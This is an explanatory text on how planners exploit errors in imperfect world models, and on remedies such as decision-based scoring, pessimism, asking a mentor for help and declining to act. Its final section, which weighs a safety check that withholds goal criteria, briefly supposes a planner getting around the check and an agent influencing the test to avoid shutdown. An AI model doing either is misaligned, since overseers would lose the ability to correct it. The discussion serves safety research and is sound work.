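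Planning worsens the effects of poor coverage because a planner searches for the highest estimates, which tend to occur where the errors are largest. Suppose it compares 100 equally good plans, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the 95 familiar plans and 5 for the five unfamiliar ones. The best-looking familiar plan will appear about 2.5 better than it is, and the best-looking unfamiliar plan about 5.8 better. The planner will choose one of the five unfamiliar plans about 84% of the time.

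### Model exploitation

Researchers call this tendency to choose actions whose value the world model overestimates "model exploitation". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it in terms of policies. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in every situation. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ really earns on average, with later rewards counting for less, and let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the total that the model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

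$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

An agent that optimizes its policy in the model may then give up the better policy for the worse one.

The main theorem concerns an agent that can vary all its action probabilities freely within some range, however narrow. It assumes that some policies in that range differ in real value and some differ in predicted value. The model is then exploitable unless real and predicted value rank every pair of policies in the same way. The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the real value and lowers the predicted one, or the reverse, the policies before and after it form an exploitable pair. If no such change exists at any policy in the range, the two rankings must be identical. The result still holds when the agent considers only nearly optimal policies.

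A model that ranks policies differently from their true order must either reverse some pair or get a tie wrong, by rating two policies as equal when one is better or by rating one higher when they are equal. The theorem shows that wrong ties can't be the only disagreements, so at least one pair must be reversed. It doesn't show that the reversals are large or that a planner will encounter them.

The paper therefore also derives a limit on their size. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any set of next states, over all situations and actions. Let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the number of steps the agent effectively looks ahead, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. Rearranging the paper's formula gives

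$$\varepsilon = \frac{H(H-1)\,\delta}{1+(H-1)\,\delta}.$$

If one policy's true value exceeds another's by more than $\varepsilon$, its value under the model cannot be lower than the other's by more than $\varepsilon$.

If $\delta$ is 1% and the agent looks 11 steps ahead, $\varepsilon$ is 1, which is the most the agent can earn in a single step. If it looks 100 steps ahead, $\varepsilon$ is about 50, half of the largest possible total reward. Keeping $\varepsilon$ at 1 over about 100 steps requires a $\delta$ of 0.01%, so an agent that looks roughly ten times as far ahead needs a model 100 times as accurate. These figures describe the worst possible model with a given $\delta$, and most models would do better. But a developer can't get $\delta$ from a backtest, because a backtest measures the average error in situations that occurred, and the worst error may be in a situation that nobody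 has been in.

### Better predictions and worse control

A falling prediction error does not guarantee better decisions, even on familiar data. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, studied LunarLander, a game about landing a simulated spacecraft. They trained a neural network as a world model on 872 games played by people and saved 100 copies of it during training. At each step of a new game, a planner used one of these copies to compare about 1,500 sequences of 25 actions, then carried out the first action of the best sequence.

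A score above 200 counted as a perfect landing, and a crash subtracted 100 points. In the most closely studied run, the planner's average score rose to 153 after 310 passes through the training data and collapsed after pass 380, even though the model's error on held-out games kept falling throughout. Five of eight runs with different random seeds collapsed. One seed collapsed to an average of −32 on one type of graphics card but ended at 158 on another. Among five runs compared on held-out error late in training, the one with the largest error had by far the best score.

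Smolyanskiy and Shock looked for a warning sign that a developer could compute without running the planner. They tried 108 summaries of the model's behavior on 17 runs, and the best had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the planner's performance. None passed a significance test that corrected for the number tried. On 12 new runs, the best summary had a correlation of −0.17 with one measure of performance and −0.09 with another. The first version of their paper used a single run to claim that one measure predicted collapse, and they have withdrawn that claim.

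The cause of the collapses remains unclear. Model exploitation is an obvious possible cause, but the planner's simulated flights stayed as close to the training data in collapsed runs as in healthy ones, although this check didn't cover the landing. The model also badly underestimated the penalty for crashing, putting it at 7 to 10 points when predicting ahead, but it did so in healthy runs too. In a second task, Reacher, none of eight runs collapsed. These results suggest that low prediction error can be a poor guide to control, but two tasks are too few to tell how often this happens.

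### Scoring models by the decisions they lead to

An alternative is to choose the model that leads to the best decisions. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, give an example in which the usual way of fitting a model makes every decision wrong. Program A succeeds with probability 0.8 and program B with probability 0.3. Each run also writes ten irrelevant yes/no entries to a log, which are "yes" with probability 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. A crude world model has only one number for each program, the chance that any of the eleven results is "yes". The best fit to all the data is

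$$\frac{0.8+10\times0.1}{11}\approx 0.16 \text{ for A}, \qquad \frac{0.3+10\times0.9}{11}\approx 0.85 \text{ for B}.$$

A planner with this model picks B every time, which lowers its success rate by 0.5. If the same model were fitted only to success or failure, the planner would pick A. A model with a separate number for each entry would avoid the problem, so the danger is greatest when a model is too simple to predict everything well and most of what it predicts doesn't matter.

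Lee and colleagues also trained a model to choose directly which of two machine-learning programs would score higher when run. It was right on 79.4% of 12,438 new pairs, compared with 53% to 62% for general-purpose language models. The comparison favors their model because it had trained on 5,000 pairs from the same 26 tasks. Its accuracy fell to 71.5% on pairs in which both programs were new. A model like this is also limited to picking the higher-scoring program, whereas a planner can use the same world model for many goals.

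A decision score has to reflect the size of the payoffs, and a count of correct choices may not. In another of Lee and colleagues' examples, one option always earns 0.6, while the other earns 0.61 with probability 0.51 and otherwise nothing. The risky option earns more 51% of the time, but the safe one earns almost twice as much on average.

Yu and colleagues recommend testing world models on the decisions they support, including a direct measure of exploitation. A developer optimizes a policy $\hat\pi$ in the model, then runs it in the real environment and computes

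$$\text{gap} = \hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi).$$

A large positive gap means the optimizer found a policy that looks good only in the model. Yu and colleagues found that essentially none of roughly forty recent papers on world models for robots and other agents reported this gap.

Scores of this kind need more data, and selecting on them brings back the original problem. If each predictor in the running example recommends acting on only 100 of the 1,000 events, only those events count towards its payoff. The standard error of its accuracy rises from 1.45 points to 4.6. The best of 1,000 predictors would then appear about 85% accurate, and the agent would expect to gain 0.39 per action but actually lose 0.20. If the score were accuracy on all 1,000 events, the agent would usually abstain.

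Real trials are noisy too. In LunarLander, the planner's scores had a standard deviation of 80 to 120 points between games, so an average over 20 games has a standard error of 18 to 27. Smolyanskiy and Shock also compared training a policy inside the world model with training it in the game itself. For each method, they chose the highest-scoring of 20 saved versions. The two winners scored 217 and 193 on the games used to choose them, but 190 and 184 on 100 new games. Most of the apparent 24-point lead came from selection, and the remaining 6 points could easily be chance. A decision score therefore needs its own holdout and trial count.

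### Discounting uncertain estimates

An agent can also correct its estimates just before it acts. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent believed beforehand, and to rank the actions by the resulting averages. Let $m_i$ be the expected true value of action $i$ given all the estimates. Whichever action $i^*$ the agent then chooses,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}\mid \text{all estimates}] = m_{i^*},$$

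so it has no reason to expect disappointment. This is the shrinkage formula applied to actions. In the payoff example it reduces 77.1% to 70%, and the agent abstains.

The remedy works only if the prior beliefs are accurate, and Ben-Haim asks where they are supposed to come from. A developer can estimate these beliefs for predictors from the spread of all the candidates' scores, but there may be no comparable data for an action that nobody has tried.

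A cruder method is to subtract from each estimate a penalty proportional to its uncertainty. In the example with 100 plans, subtracting one standard deviation from each estimate reduces the chance of choosing an unfamiliar plan from 84% to about 40%, and subtracting two reduces it to about 9%. With the same penalty, the agent would usually reject an unfamiliar plan that really was better.

Ben-Haim describes a method that needs no probabilities. The agent sets the lowest value $q$ that it can accept. If an action has an estimated value of $v$ and an error scale of $s$, the agent computes

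$$\frac{v-q}{s},$$

the number of error units by which the estimate could be too high before the action became unacceptable. It then chooses the action that tolerates the most error. Suppose one action has an estimate of 10 and an error scale of 4, while another has 8 and 1. An agent that needs at least 5 should take the second action, which tolerates 3 units of error against 1.25. An agent that needs at least 7.5 should take the first, which tolerates 0.63 units against 0.5.

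Both methods depend on a good measure of uncertainty. Developers often use disagreement among several models, but models trained on the same data may share an error, and then they agree where the agent should be careful. Another common measure is distance from the training data. In the LunarLander runs, this distance did not rise as control collapsed, so penalizing it might not have helped.

### Plans that work under every plausible model

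When several models fit the past about equally well, an agent can look for a plan that does well under all of them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that does this. It ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover, say, 95% of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case:

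$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal M} V_\nu(\pi),$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the set of models it kept and $V_\nu(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under model $\nu$. If the true model is in the set, the worst-case value can't be higher than the real value. The estimate is then never inflated, however many policies the agent compares.

The two epidemic models from the previous section fit the same early case counts, but stopping the epidemic requires cutting transmission by more than two-thirds in model A and by more than 29% in model B. An agent that planned with model B alone might cut transmission by half, which would fail if model A is true. If failing to stop the epidemic is far worse than imposing strict measures, the cautious agent cuts transmission by more than two-thirds, even though this is stricter than necessary if model B is true.

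To use this method, the developer has to keep every model the search finds that fits nearly as well as the best one, because the agent needs the information in those models too.

Cohen and Hutter's agent sometimes lets a mentor choose the action, because an agent that fears the worst would otherwise rarely learn anything new. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its requests for help become vanishingly rare. They also prove that if a given kind of event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause it. These guarantees require the true model to be among those the agent considers, and the calculations are far too large to carry out exactly. Cohen and Hutter also cite a 2003 experiment in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

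### Asking for help when models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose an agent that imitates a human demonstrator and asks the demonstrator to act when its models disagree. It keeps a set of plausible models of what the demonstrator would do. For each action $a$, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives:

$$p(a) = \min_{\pi\in\Pi} \pi(a), \qquad \Pr(\text{ask}) = 1-\sum_a p(a).$$

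Suppose one model gives the demonstrator a 70% chance of turning left and a 30% chance of turning right, while another gives 50% to each. The agent turns left with probability 50%, turns right with probability 30% and asks with probability 20%. If one model gave left a 100% chance and the other gave right a 100% chance, the agent would always ask.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent's requests for help become rare over time, and that an event unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the agent in charge. They tested the method in a simulated travel agency with about half a million possible models of the demonstrator. Clients left if their restaurant recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the agent asked for help an average of 487 times per run, on about 4% of the steps that needed a recommendation, and no client left.

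*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the idea to agents that pursue rewards in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The agent asks a mentor for help and applies what it learns to similar situations. The paper proves that the agent's total losses and number of questions both grow more slowly than time, so the average of each per step approaches zero.

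Agreement among models is reassuring only if their errors differ. If three predictors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three agree on 37% of events. When they agree, they are right 92.7% of the time, and acting would earn 0.71 in the payoff example. If the three always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every event and still be right only 70% of the time. The method is also hard to apply to today's systems without losing its guarantees, because ordinary training returns a single network rather than a ranked set of plausible ones.

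Whether the agent should ask also depends on how much asking reduces its payoff. Suppose a human expert is right 95% of the time and asking subtracts 0.5. The average payoff from asking is then $0.8-0.5=0.3$ per decision, so the agent should act alone only if its own forecast is more than 82.5% likely to be right.

### Declining to act

An agent with no one to ask can still decline to act when it isn't confident enough. Lee and colleagues report their model's accuracy at different levels of confidence. If each right choice scored 1 and each wrong choice scored −3, the results would be as follows.

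| Rule | Share of pairs acted on | Accuracy | Average payoff over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 100% | 79.4% | 0.18 |
| Act if confidence is above 70% | 72% | 86.8% | 0.34 |
| Act if confidence is above 90% | 38% | 95.2% | 0.31 |

Declining the less certain choices nearly doubles the payoff, because the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on the test pairs. But a planner that searches for actions with high confidence will tend to find those whose confidence is too high.

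After a heavy search, the agent can raise its standard instead. The guarantee for 1,000 candidates fixed in advance allows an error of 7.3 points, so an agent that needs 75% accuracy would act only on a score above 82.3%. With a million candidates, the score would have to exceed 84.4%. This rule almost always prevents losing bets, but it rejects many predictors that are good enough. Declining to act also requires a safe alternative. In an epidemic, the agent would have to use the same uncertain models to predict the result of doing nothing.

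### Withholding part of the goal

A plan may also look good because the developer described the goal badly. One proposal for catching such plans is to describe the goal in several overlapping ways, give the planner some of the criteria and withhold the rest as a holdout. For example, the developer might ask an agent for a hot cup of coffee on the desk within five minutes, and withhold the criteria that the plan should make little noise and leave the kitchen undamaged. A plan that meets the withheld criteria without being optimized for them is less likely to exploit a loophole in the goal.

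Critics object that the check would also reject clever solutions the developer hadn't expected. Supporters answer that the developer should withhold only things people want, such as quiet, and not guesses about what a good plan looks like. The check also gets weaker with repeated use, because the withheld criteria become a reused holdout if the developer rewrites the goal after each failure until some plan passes.

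A planner that knows about the check could look for a way around it. The proposed answer is to give the agent a conditional goal of pursuing the task if the task's goal is correctly specified and shutting down otherwise. To find out whether it is correctly specified, the agent would work out what it would plan if there were no check, then apply the withheld criteria to that plan. Supporters compare such an agent to a patient who wants an accurate medical test because the right treatment depends on the result. Critics reply that accurate results are useful to the agent only if it already wants what people want. An agent that preferred finishing the task to shutting down would have a reason to influence the test.

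The check can also fail when the world model is wrong, because the agent uses that model to predict whether a plan will meet the withheld criteria. If the model wrongly predicts that the kitchen will be undamaged, the plan passes. Catching that error takes a separately built model or a trial in the real world.
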